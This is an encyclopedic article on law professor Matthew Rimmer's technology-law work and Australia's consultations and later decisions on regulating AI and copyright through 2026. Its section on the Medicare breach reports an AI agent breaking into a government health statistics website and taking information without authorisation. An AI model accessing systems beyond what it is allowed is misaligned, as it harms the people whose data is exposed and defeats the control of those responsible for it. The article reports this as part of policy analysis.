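# Matthew Rimmer and Australia's consultations on safe and responsible AI

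## Rimmer's work on technology law before the AI consultations

Matthew Rimmer, an Australian legal scholar, is Professor of Intellectual Property and Innovation Law at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. He writes about intellectual property, the laws (copyright, patents, designs, trade marks and trade secrets) that give people exclusive rights over creations and inventions. When the Australian government asked the public in 2023 and 2024 how it should regulate artificial intelligence, Rimmer had already worked on the law of new technologies for more than two decades and had often recommended changes directly to governments.

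According to his QUT staff profile, Rimmer has a University Medal in literature and a law degree from the Australian National University, and a doctorate from the University of New South Wales on "the social life of copyright law". He taught at the Australian National University until 2015, then moved to QUT. His four monographs cover digital copyright, biotechnology patents, clean technology and the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement. He has also edited a handbook on Indigenous intellectual property and co-edited a book on 3D printing, and he works on tobacco control.

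Some of Rimmer's advice to governments took the form of submissions, which are written responses that people or organisations send to a government or parliamentary inquiry. Typically the inquiry publishes a paper with questions or draft findings and invites responses by a closing date. The Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, publishes the submissions it receives. Its *Right to repair* page, for example, lists the submissions to one inquiry and marks those with confidential parts. A persuasive submission may lead to a hearing for its author or shape a recommendation in the final report, but neither the submission nor the report is binding.

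### Human inventors and human authors

In 2019 a team called the Artificial Inventor Project filed patent applications that named a machine, DABUS, as the inventor. The team wanted to challenge the norm that only people invent. The applicant was Stephen Thaler, the owner of DABUS. WIPO (2019), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, described DABUS as a type of AI-based "creativity machine".

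Under patent statutes, a patent goes to the inventor or to someone who takes the right from the inventor, such as an employer. If a machine is not legally an inventor, there is no right for its owner to take. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* recounts how the UK Supreme Court applied this reasoning to Thaler's case in December 2023. The court held that an inventor under the British statute must be a natural person. Thaler's fallback was the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. The court replied that the doctrine covers tangible things produced by other tangible things, and an invention is not tangible. Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, stressed that the court was only interpreting a statute, and he did not address the policy question of whether the law should allow patents on what machines devise.

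Australia reached the same result on appeal. A Federal Court judge accepted in 2021 that DABUS could be an inventor, but the court's appeal bench reversed that ruling in 2022, and the High Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

Australian courts had earlier settled a matching rule for copyright in a dispute over telephone directories. A computerised database had turned subscribers' names, addresses and numbers into the finished listings, and the Full Federal Court held that the directories had no human author and therefore no copyright. Justice Perram accepted that a program is normally a tool, and that the person who uses it to direct the form of a work is the author. But if the operator does not control that form, Perram reasoned, the work has no author, much as "a plane with its autopilot engaged is flying itself". IPwars infers that a picture or text from one or two simple prompts would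 get no copyright in Australia. It is much less clear whether output from long and detailed instructions would.

### Fair dealing and the missing exception

The rules on copying matter more than the rules on authorship to companies that build AI systems, because training a model involves copying large numbers of works. Australian law permits copying without the owner's permission only under its fair dealing exceptions, which cover a closed list of purposes: criticism and review, research and study, news reporting, judicial proceedings, parody and satire, and (added later) access for people with a disability. The United States instead has an open-ended defence of fair use, which courts can apply to purposes that legislators did not anticipate.

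Australia has no text and data mining exception, which would let AI developers copy works for computer analysis without permission. Rita Matulionyte argues that this puts the country's AI industry at a disadvantage, since developers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan can rely on exceptions. In 2023, however, it was uncertain whether developers in the United States could do so, because authors were suing AI companies there and the outcome was open, according to the blog IPwars. The blog also raised the questions of whether an Australian developer could call training "research or study", whether anyone would train models in Australia if not, and how authors would get paid if copying were free.

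In 2014 the ALRC, Australia's federal law reform commission, recommended that the country adopt fair use, partly to make it more attractive to technology investors. Rimmer (2014), in *The Fight for Fair Use in Australia*, praised the report and criticised the Attorney-General of the day for his hostility to it. He quoted with approval a passage in which the commission called fair use an appropriate tool for assessing uses such as "data mining and text mining". Those uses are close to AI training, but the quotation says little about his views on AI training. The commission wrote the passage years before today's generative AI, and it described a way to judge each use on its merits rather than a blanket permission to mine.

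Rimmer (2016) argued in *Malcolm Turnbull, Copyright Law Reform, And The Innovation Agenda* that Silicon Valley start-ups had thrived with the protection of fair use, while narrow fair dealing left Australian innovators open to infringement claims. In *The Foxfire of Fair Use*, Rimmer (2017) called Google's victory over the Authors Guild an important milestone. The American courts had held that it was fair use for Google to scan books still in copyright to build a searchable database.

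Two further official reviews, in 2015 and 2016, joined the ALRC in recommending fair use, and in 2021 Rimmer was still asking for it. Only a fragment had got through: the government took up the commission's fallback proposal, a new fair dealing purpose for disability access. Anyone judging what a submission can achieve in Australia should keep that record in mind. (Among the politicians Rimmer listed in 2014 as sympathetic to reform was Ed Husic, then in opposition. In 2023 Husic was the minister in charge of the government's work on safe and responsible AI.)

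### "The Wild West of Robot Law"

Rimmer (2017) turned to robots in *The Wild West of Robot Law*, a short piece for the magazine *Australasian Science*. He starts with the television series *Westworld*, about a theme park populated by androids, and claims early on that robotics is still a frontier, which social norms and the marketplace regulate as much as legal rules do. He does not defend this claim at length or name any Australian statute that falls short. The rest of the piece mostly surveys other people's proposals.

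The longest part concerns Europe. In January 2017 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee approved, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, a report calling for European rules on robotics. As Rimmer summarises it, the committee wanted a legal definition of "smart robots" and a register of them. It asked for an in-depth evaluation of liability (who pays when a robot does harm) and of insurance schemes to cover the cost. It also wanted a charter with a code of ethics for robotics engineers, and licences for both designers and users of robots. The principles behind the charter included precaution, accountability, privacy and reversibility. Rimmer does not say which of these Australia should copy. He also does not mention the Parliament's idea of giving some autonomous robots legal personality, which AI and robotics experts protested against in an open letter in 2018.

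Rimmer likewise reports both sides of the debate over a robot tax without endorsing either. Bill Gates had argued that if a factory worker pays income tax on $50,000 worth of work, the state should impose a similar level of tax on a robot that does the same job. The money could fund retraining for people displaced by automation. Critics answered that such a tax would discourage research and innovation.

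Rimmer mostly describes the disagreement on intellectual property too, although it is his specialty. Australia's High Court insists on human authorship. Some American jurists and theorists have looked for ways to fit machine-made works into copyright, and the European committee wanted criteria for deciding when the output of a computer or robot counts as an "own intellectual creation". Japanese, Korean and German companies led patent filings on robotics. The makers of *RoboCop* asserted trade mark rights against security firms, and Lucasfilm holds a trade mark on "Droid". Rimmer notes that some people in the field had responded to all these claims with open licensing, under which owners let others use and build on their work, but he does not say whether he thinks they were right.

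Rimmer went beyond reporting in two places. He wrote that health care needed appropriate rules, standards and codes for robots in surgery, patient care and prosthetics, citing past conflicts over medical liability. He closed by describing the new regulatory efforts as an attempt to "civilize" the frontier before *Westworld* became a reality. He therefore favoured writing rules for robots, but did not say who should enforce them or whether AI needed its own statute.

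### Greenwashing, repair and site-blocking

Rimmer was far more specific about regulatory design when the subject was advertising. In July 2023, a month after the government opened its first AI consultation, QUT (2023) publicised his submission to a Senate inquiry into greenwashing, the practice of misleading consumers about a product's or company's environmental record. He described the existing regime as "fragmented and fractured", with the rules split across consumer law, competition policy, corporations law, advertising standards and intellectual property. He proposed a new independent regulator with specialist knowledge, and specific offences, penalties and remedies for false green marketing. He named the European Union's planned Green Claims Directive as the model to follow.

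He had evidence that the problem was widespread. In October 2022, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, had checked 247 businesses in eight sectors and found vague claims, false comparisons and missing substantiation. He also judged the advertising industry's self-regulation a failure, giving the example of a complaint about Shell Australia's plan to be a net zero business by 2050. The complainants cited internal Shell emails stating that net zero was not a company business plan, but the industry's panel dismissed the complaint.

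One objection to the proposal is that Australia already had a regulator that dealt with greenwashing. The ACCC had won a $125 million penalty from Volkswagen over its cheating on emissions tests. Rimmer called it the country's most vigilant regulator of greenwashing, but said its interest had risen and fallen with the priorities of governments. That is a fair reason to want a body with a single job, although such a body would depend on the same governments for its budget. Two years after the proposal, Mondaq reported that a Senate committee was still inviting submissions on greenwashing, with its report due in June 2026.

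Rimmer showed the same distrust of voluntary codes in his work on the right to repair, the idea that owners and independent repairers should have the parts, tools and information to fix products. *A Submission on the Right to Repair* made 25 recommendations to the Productivity Commission in 2021. One concerned a scheme that obliged carmakers to share repair information. Rimmer objected that it covered only one industry, and asked for a general system across all technologies, with binding standards instead of self-regulatory codes of conduct. On copyright, he supported the Commission's suggestion of a new exception for repair information but preferred a broad fair use defence, because Australian courts had interpreted fair dealing narrowly. He also wanted the law to stop manufacturers from using contracts to override such exceptions. In a public statement issued by QUT (2021) during the inquiry,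 he called repair "a critical issue of consumer rights and competition policy".

Rimmer also opposed copyright site-blocking, under which film, television and music companies go to court to have internet providers block websites. In *Australia's Stop Online Piracy Act*, Rimmer (2019) argued that the regime, which Parliament had expanded in 2018, threatened consumer rights, competition and internet freedom. He called for an Australian bill of rights for the digital age.

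These works show how Rimmer reasons about regulation, but not what he recommended on AI, and it isn't obvious how his positions would carry over. His preference for binding rules and specialist enforcement would suit a strict AI law. His copyright writing is harder to apply to AI. In his fair use essays, the copier is often a start-up and the complainant an established film studio or publisher. With a large AI model, the copier may be one of the richest companies in the world and the complainant a novelist. He might have further reasons to hesitate over free copying, since he edited a handbook on Indigenous intellectual property.

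AI was among Rimmer's stated research interests by 2021. His QUT profile lists "the regulation of robotics and artificial intelligence" as part of his current research, and Onalytica's *Interview with Matthew Rimmer* (2021) introduces him with the same line, though his answers are all about 3D printing. The profile's selected publications, the latest from 2020, include nothing on AI. A later biography on The Conversation, which mentions a book from 2023, no longer has the line about robotics and AI. It lists his current research as sustainable development and the right to repair, greenwashing, access to medicines, and tobacco.

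## The 2023 and 2024 consultations and Rimmer's submissions

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources twice asked the public how the country should regulate AI. In June 2023 it published a discussion paper, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia". In September 2024 it published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails, which would be legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Rimmer often made submissions to inquiries of this kind, and his submission on greenwashing dates from around the time of the first consultation. But no submission by him to either AI consultation has been found, nor any record that he made one, so it is unknown what, if anything, he recommended to the department.

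Rimmer may still have responded without his submission being published. In November 2023 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2023) counted more than 500 submissions on the discussion paper, of which the Department had published 448. On its *Published responses* page for the 2024 consultation, the Department reports that most but not all respondents agreed to publication, and warns that some submissions may be missing because of technical problems. Rimmer's QUT profile lists no AI submission, but its most recent dated activities are from 2021, before either consultation. His biography on the academic repository bepress doesn't mention one either. Rimmer is not among the named submitters to a separate 2024 Senate committee inquiry into AI, although the committee withheld some names.

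QUT's online repository holds a response to the 2023 consultation, *Discussion Paper Submission* (2023), but four other QUT researchers wrote it: Simcock, Godfrey, Huggins and Burdon. They work on privacy, public law and digital technologies. Simcock and colleagues accepted that the law needed technical changes, but thought the deeper issue was how federal law should protect citizens' fundamental rights.

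### The discussion paper and the interim response

The first consultation opened on 1 June 2023. The Department originally planned to close it on 26 July (Mondaq, 2023), but the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* gives the final closing date as 4 August. The Department wanted views on how the government could reduce the risks of AI. In *Submission*, written on behalf of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, Floreani (2023) explained that the Department was open to many methods, including regulations, technical standards, principles and business practices.

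*Regulation of (generative) AI requires continuous oversight*, by Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung, counts 20 questions in the discussion paper. Several were broad, such as which risks existing law failed to cover. Others asked for a choice, including three reproduced in Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*. In these, the Department asked where transparency would do most to reduce risk and improve public confidence (question 9), whether respondents supported a risk-based approach (question 14), and whether such an approach should be voluntary or compulsory (question 20). Under a risk-based approach, the duties on an AI system grow with the harm it could do.

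The Gradient Institute's *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) warned that the discussion paper's version of the risk-based approach would not match controls to each application's particular risks. A hospital or a bank can't work out which precautions it needs from a broad risk level. The institute also objected that the Department had overlooked the dangers to public safety from "frontier" models, the most capable general models of the day.

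The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. More than a fifth of the submissions had come from individuals, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables. The government concluded that existing regulation did not fully address the risks of AI. It said it would consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, covering testing, transparency and accountability, and set up an expert body to advise on them. Under accountability, iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* lists training for developers and deployers, possible certification, and clearer expectations of the organisations responsible.

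Ed Husic, the minister in charge, said the government had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI. The submissions are weak evidence of what Australians in general wanted, because people who write to a government about AI are likely to care about it more than most. They are better evidence of which arguments officials received, and some can be traced in the government's text. Campbell (2024) reported in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* that the government had cited a submission by ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making that spans nine universities.

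### The proposals paper

The second consultation was much shorter. It ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024 and drew over 300 submissions, 275 of which the Department had published by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, *Taking responsibility*, 2024). The Department asked how to define high-risk AI, what duties should apply to it, and what kind of legislation should contain them. On the day the consultation opened, the government also released a voluntary standard so that businesses could adopt similar practices before any law required them. It promised to update the standard as practice changed overseas (Scimex, 2024).

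In the proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department suggested judging most systems by their use. Whoever assessed a system would consider possible harm to a person's human rights, health or safety, and any legal or similarly significant effect on that person. They would also consider harm to groups, including to the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. They would then weigh how severe and widespread these harms could be. But the Department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, reasoning that nobody can foresee every use of such a model.

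Principles like these can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but a business may struggle to tell whether they cover its own product. In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the think tank Per Capita wanted a list of specific high-risk activities instead. A list is easier to follow but needs updating.

Under the ten guardrails, developers (who build AI) and deployers (who put it to use) would have to:

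1. set up and publish an accountability process, including a strategy for complying with the rules;
2. run a risk management process to identify and reduce risks;
3. protect AI systems, and manage the quality and provenance of data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use;
5. make it possible for people to control a system or intervene in it;
6. tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
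7. give people whom a system affects a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to assess compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are checks to certify that they comply.

The Department offered three ways to make these duties law. Under the domain-specific option, Parliament would write the guardrails into existing statutes, one area at a time. Under the framework option, a new Act would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, and Parliament would amend existing statutes so that existing regulators could enforce the guardrails. Under the whole-of-economy option, a single AI Act would contain the duties and the means of enforcing them, possibly with a new regulator.

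### A recruitment tool under the guardrails

Suppose a developer copies thousands of books without permission, trains a language model on them and builds the model into a tool that ranks job applications. An employer in Brisbane buys the tool. The tool would very probably count as high-risk, since it could discriminate by sex, age or race, and missing out on a job affects a person significantly.

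Guardrail 3 (data governance) would apply mainly to the developer, who would have to use data that suited the purpose, obtain it legally and disclose its sources. Whether books are suitable depends partly on bias. A model trained on a century of novels may have learned old assumptions about who becomes a nurse and who becomes an engineer, so the developer would need to test for that bias and correct it.

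"Legally obtained" is harder to apply. A developer who had bought every book would have obtained them legally in one sense, but might still have infringed copyright by copying them for training. The answer could also depend on where the copying took place. In Australia, the copying would have to fit one of the narrow fair dealing purposes. In the United States, American law would govern it, and the developer could argue fair use. The answer might therefore differ for two tools that behave identically, unless the legislation specified which country's law to apply.

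The usefulness of disclosure would also depend largely on how detailed it had to be. An author who wants to know whether a developer copied her novel needs a list of titles, because she would learn almost nothing from a statement that the training data included "published books".

Guardrail 6 (telling users) would matter most to the employer, which would have to tell applicants that AI was helping to rank them and, if a chatbot conducted the first interview, that they were talking to a machine. This would help an applicant who suspected unfair treatment, because a person can't challenge a decision under guardrail 7 without knowing how the employer made it. It would not help the author, who is not a user of the tool. The employer would depend on guardrail 8, since it probably doesn't know what is in the training data unless the developer discloses it.

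The choice of legislative option would determine who enforces the guardrails. Under the domain-specific option, several bodies would share the work. The Fair Work Ombudsman enforces workplace law, the Australian Human Rights Commission handles discrimination complaints, and the OAIC, the federal information commissioner's office, regulates privacy. Each could enforce the guardrails that Parliament added to the statute it administers. Protecting books would be harder, because no Australian regulator polices ordinary copyright infringement and authors have to sue. Parliament would need to find another body to enforce the duty to disclose training data, or leave the duty out.

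The framework option would give all these bodies the same definitions, so "high-risk" would mean the same in privacy and workplace law, but they would still divide the case among them. Under a single AI Act, one regulator could examine the developer's data and the employer's notices together. Its role would overlap with those of the existing bodies, however, and someone would have to decide which body dealt with a biased ranking. None of the three options would itself change the Copyright Act, so the author would still have to bring her own infringement claim.

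### A new regulator or existing law

Many submitters wanted an "AI Commissioner", but they proposed different roles for it. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed an independent expert adviser. It argued that Australia should start by enforcing its existing laws, with the commissioner helping regulators and businesses apply them to AI (UTS 2023). In its *Submission to the DISR*, the consumer group CHOICE recommended a commissioner with civil and criminal penalty powers who could also intervene in a market when consumers were suffering significant harm. In 2024, Per Capita asked for a commissioner to regulate AI across the economy under a new Act. The Australian Human Rights Commission also argued for an AI Commissioner in *Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), and it supported an Australian AI Act.

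Other submitters doubted that AI was the right thing to regulate. ADM+S argued in 2023 for rules about activities and outcomes rather than a technology. The UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), from a group of technology law scholars in Sydney, questioned whether the law needed a definition of AI. The scholars preferred the approach of Switzerland, which then had no general AI statute, to the European Union's. The Center for Data Innovation, in Washington, made a similar case in ITIF's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024). The Center urged the government to set objectives for each sector before adopting guardrails, and to act on demonstrated risks instead of public fears.

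The recruitment example shows why this is a serious objection. A prejudiced manager reading paper applications can do the same harm as a biased tool, and a law about AI would not apply to the manager. But the tool adds other problems, because the employer can't inspect how it works and one developer's mistake can affect applicants at hundreds of companies. Existing discrimination law can prohibit the result without giving anyone the information they need to prove it. ADM+S researchers seem to have accepted something like this by 2024. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that both the existing laws and the systems for enforcing them were not fit for purpose. That position is compatible with wanting rules that are mostly about outcomes.

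Submitters also disagreed about whether rules should be binding. Reset Tech Australia opposed both voluntary schemes and co-regulation, in which industry writes the code and a regulator enforces it. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023) called for binding rules and a category of "unacceptable risk". Business groups accepted some regulation but worried about the burden. In its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), the employers' association Ai Group asked the government to spare companies undue burdens, especially small and medium-sized ones. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the AIIA, which represents the information technology industry, supported clear risk-based rules that left room for innovation. The Law Council of Australia, which represents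 the legal profession, was more favourable. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), it thought the Department had prepared its paper thoughtfully and had tried to reduce harm without unduly limiting innovation.

Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy group, made a more technical complaint in *Mandatory Guardrails*. It welcomed the Department's new attention to catastrophic harm, including weapons, loss of control over advanced systems, and accidents with AI agents, the kind of frontier risks that the Gradient Institute had found missing a year earlier. But it objected to applying the same ten guardrails to every high-risk system and every general-purpose model, because the duties would be too heavy for some and too light for others. A small company that adapts an existing model to sort invoices has little in common with a laboratory that trains the most capable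 model in the world. Separate tiers would fix this, although the government would have to define them and keep revising them as models improved. Greenleaf and colleagues had argued in 2023 that generative AI needed continuous oversight, which would make such revisions easier.

### Copyright, trade secrets and First Nations art

Copyright was peripheral to both consultations. UTS (2024) noted that the guardrails were meant to work alongside separate reforms to copyright, privacy law and other areas. But Guardrails 3 and 6 were relevant to what developers had copied and whether a given work was machine-generated, both of which matter to copyright owners.

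The strongest industry objection concerned trade secrets. In an October 2024 submission on AI and copyright, the AIIA opposed any indiscriminate duty to disclose training data sources, datasets and collection processes. It repeated a concern from its guardrails submission that guardrails 3 and 6 could force companies to reveal confidential information and lose their competitive advantage. This objection is more persuasive for how a company filters and weights its data, which may be a real trade secret, than for the fact that it copied a particular novel. Keeping that fact secret also keeps the novelist from finding out about a possible infringement. The association asked for selective disclosure, and one compromise would be to give the full details to a regulator in confidence and publish only a list of works.

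Rita Matulionyte considered how the same guardrails related to copyright law in *Australia's proposed Guardrails for High-Risk AI and Copyright Law* (2024), an article on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. She welcomed more transparency but thought guardrail 6 was too broad, because it seemed to require disclosure whenever anyone used AI. She doubted that this made sense for light editing, or for a film in which AI had produced only a small part. She thought the public might not care whether AI had helped to make an advertising poster, and that too many labels could make people ignore the important ones. She also noted that the duties applied to developers and deployers, so a user could remove a label without breaching them, and suggested that policymakers consider banning the removal of AI labels.

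Copyright protects only part of what First Nations peoples could lose to AI training. Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property is a broader term that covers their heritage and knowledge, including stories and styles that may be too old or too widely shared for copyright. Swinburne University of Technology (2024) cited the training of general-purpose models on First Nations artworks as an example of cultural harm. It noted that the proposed guardrails sought to extend protection to cultural rights, with implications for First Nations intellectual property, cultural protocols and data sovereignty (the principle that communities should control data about themselves). But a duty to obtain data legally would not help much where the law gives a community no right to refuse the use of its material.

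In an earlier submission on copyright to the Australian Law Reform Commission, Rimmer listed his research on the misappropriation of Indigenous art and on Indigenous performers' rights. That research was not about AI, so it does not show what he thought of the guardrails.

### Human rights and redress

Digital Rights Watch put human rights first in its 2023 summary of its position. A year later, the Australian Human Rights Commission explained that the wording of the law would matter because Australia has no national human rights act, so an official deciding whether an AI system threatened human rights could not turn to one statute. The commission welcomed the Department's inclusion of human rights in the test for high-risk AI, but wanted any classification method to refer expressly to the relevant sources of law. Otherwise, a company assessing its own product might consider only the rights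 it already knew from discrimination or privacy law.

Swinburne was concerned about the people most exposed to a mistake, and pointed to predictive policing and surveillance, where biased systems could add to the over-representation of First Nations people in the criminal justice system. CHOICE proposed a digital ombudsman who could decide ordinary consumers' complaints about online harm, including harm from AI. A free complaints service like this might help a rejected job applicant more than a right to sue, because few people can afford to take an employer and a software company to court over a ranking they have never seen.

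## Australia's decisions on AI rules and copyright since late 2024

The Department's proposals paper had offered three ways to make its guardrails law. In November 2024 the Senate's Labor-chaired Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence urged the Labor government to choose the strongest, a single AI Act for high-risk uses across the economy. The government has not introduced one, and it set the guardrails aside a year later. It promised binding safety rules, for a much smaller group of companies, only after an AI agent broke into a government website in 2026.

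### The proposed AI Act

The committee wanted the Act to define high-risk AI by principles and to include an open-ended list of examples, including general-purpose models.

Two opposition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they accepted that Australia might need an AI Act, but only as a last resort, to fill gaps that Parliament could not close by amending existing statutes. They relied on submissions from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the technology industry group DIGI, which had all pointed to laws that already covered many uses of AI. They also thought the list redundant because good principles would cover everything on it, although a list is easier for a business to follow.

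The committee wanted the definition of high-risk AI to include uses that affect people's rights at work. Senators McGrath and Reynolds replied that not every use of AI by people at work was high-risk, but the committee had not said it was. They also called the government's "complete inaction" on AI a disgrace, and quoted its admission in January 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms before they occurred. That admission is an argument for new law, but it does not show whether one Act or many amendments would work better.

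In an August 2025 interim report on data and digital technology, the Productivity Commission took a position close to the dissenters'. It treated AI-specific regulation as a last resort and recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing gaps in existing law.

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and did not go ahead with the guardrails. It chose to rely on existing laws, with help from a new AI Safety Institute. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government said it was considering ways to prevent particular harms, including infringements of Indigenous data sovereignty.

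The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee in March, after sixteen months. It dealt with the recommendations in groups, neither accepted nor rejected the proposed Act, and did not mention the ten guardrails. It said established laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, work and other subjects would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI. The AI Safety Institute would receive $29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but it would not be a regulator itself.

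One duty in the reply resembles guardrail 6, on telling people about automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions they make about people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information they use to make them. The employer with the recruitment tool might have to mention it there. A rejected applicant who read the policy would learn that the employer used such a tool, but not why it ranked her low. The committee had also asked for a right to request meaningful information about such decisions. The government said it was considering this right as part of its work on automated decisions in government services, which might not help someone rejected by a private employer.

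### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and took information without authorisation. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, and the service is a public website linked to Australia's universal health scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it is not clear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

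In July, before it knew of the breach, the government announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI", which mostly dealt with data centres rather than AI systems. In the joint media release *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton promised legal duties for large data centres to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. They also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and expected Parliament to legislate the standards early in 2027. In mid-2026, the government separately listed its AI safety priorities, including further privacy reform and a digital duty of care that would oblige companies to design for safety.

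The breach changed the purpose of the standards. By late September the government was considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced that the standards would include safety and security duties for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, and that a new regulator would enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.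 The AI Safety Institute would assess the models and leave enforcement to the regulator.

Several of these duties resemble the guardrails on risk management, data protection and testing. The guardrails would have applied to anyone who built or used high-risk AI, including an employer with a recruitment tool, whereas the November plan is for the companies that make the most advanced models. The plan addresses the concern about frontier systems that the Gradient Institute raised in 2023, but does little for job applicants. The announced duties also omit the guardrail that would have required developers to disclose the sources of their training data.

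Criminal law is less settled. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, but several commit it only to "consider" a change. One idea is to make it an offence for a company to develop a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, who said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and it may be impossible to show that anyone at the company intended what its agent did. The new offence would address that difficulty, but its reach would depend largely on what courts regarded as reasonable steps, at a time when methods for controlling agents are still imperfect.

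The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing and how the government would know they were competent. The government may also have been slow to respond to the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

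By early December 2026 Australia still had no general AI law and no mandatory guardrails. The government had promised a new regulator but had not yet created it or said how large its penalties would be.

### The rejected copyright exception

The parties on the Senate committee had disagreed less about copyright. The committee described AI companies' use of creative work as "unprecedented theft". It recommended that developers disclose the copyright works in their training data, and obtain licences and pay for them. It also asked the government to consult urgently on how to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on their work. McGrath and Reynolds supported that consultation and called on developers to be open about what they had used, but did not endorse a legal duty to disclose it. They reported that when the inquiry asked Meta, Amazon and Google whether they trained on copyright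 works, the companies did not respond, or said that they could not build models otherwise, or said they had used so much data that nobody could know.

In its August 2025 interim report, by contrast, the Productivity Commission asked for views on an exception that would add text and data mining to the list of fair dealing purposes. The exception would have let developers train models in Australia without a licence, provided the copying was fair. Rimmer had advised the Commission on the right to repair, but no submission from him on this proposal has come to light, nor has any comment by him on the later copyright decisions, the National AI Plan or the response to the Medicare breach.

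Creators objected strongly, and in October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. That month, prominent musicians told a Senate committee that AI companies should pay properly for training on their work.

Rowland's decision kept the existing law but did not settle how creators would get paid. Her department took three subjects to its Copyright and AI Reference Group, which includes people from the creative, media and technology sectors. The Australian Government described these subjects in March 2026 as licensing, the copyright status of material made with AI, and cheaper enforcement, perhaps through a small claims forum. They did not include the Senate committee's proposed duty to disclose training data. Without that duty, a small claims forum would be of limited use to an author, who would first have to find out that a company had copied her book.

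In July 2026 Albanese seemed to firm up the government's position when he said that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI "without the artist's control". AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) took this as a promise to stop companies from using work without consent, compensation or credit, and Scimex reported that he had ruled out any copyright waiver for AI firms. Yet "control" is looser than "consent", because it could mean that companies need an artist's permission before copying her work or, in a weaker sense, only that she can tell them to stop. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) was more cautious than the news reports and described copyright reform as unresolved.

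### The opt-out plan

On 15 September, David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the two options in them. Under the first, an AI company that had made financial deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian material that its owners had not protected. Under the second, the company would sign deals with industry bodies and with collecting societies, which license works and collect royalties for their members. These deals would also cover creators in the same industry who were not members. Under both options, creators who wanted to keep their work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it.

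At present, a company that wants to copy a novel for AI training in Australia generally needs the novelist's permission. If she belongs to no collecting society, has never negotiated with an AI company and ignores the company's email, it does not have that permission. Under either option, the company could copy her novel even if she never replied.

To refuse, she would have to do something that a company's software could detect. Website owners already use a small text file to ask automated programs not to copy their pages, and a publisher could put a similar marker in an ebook. But the marker would protect only the copy that carried it, and her novel might also be on a bookseller's site, in a library's collection and on a pirate site, none of which she controls. If a company had already trained a model on the book, adding a marker afterwards would not remove what the model had learned. A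 register of titles would work better, since a company could check it wherever it found the text, but somebody would have to run the register and make sure that companies checked it.

An opt-out is even less suitable for some First Nations material. A museum may hold the only digital recording of a traditional story, so the museum rather than the community would decide whether to protect the file.

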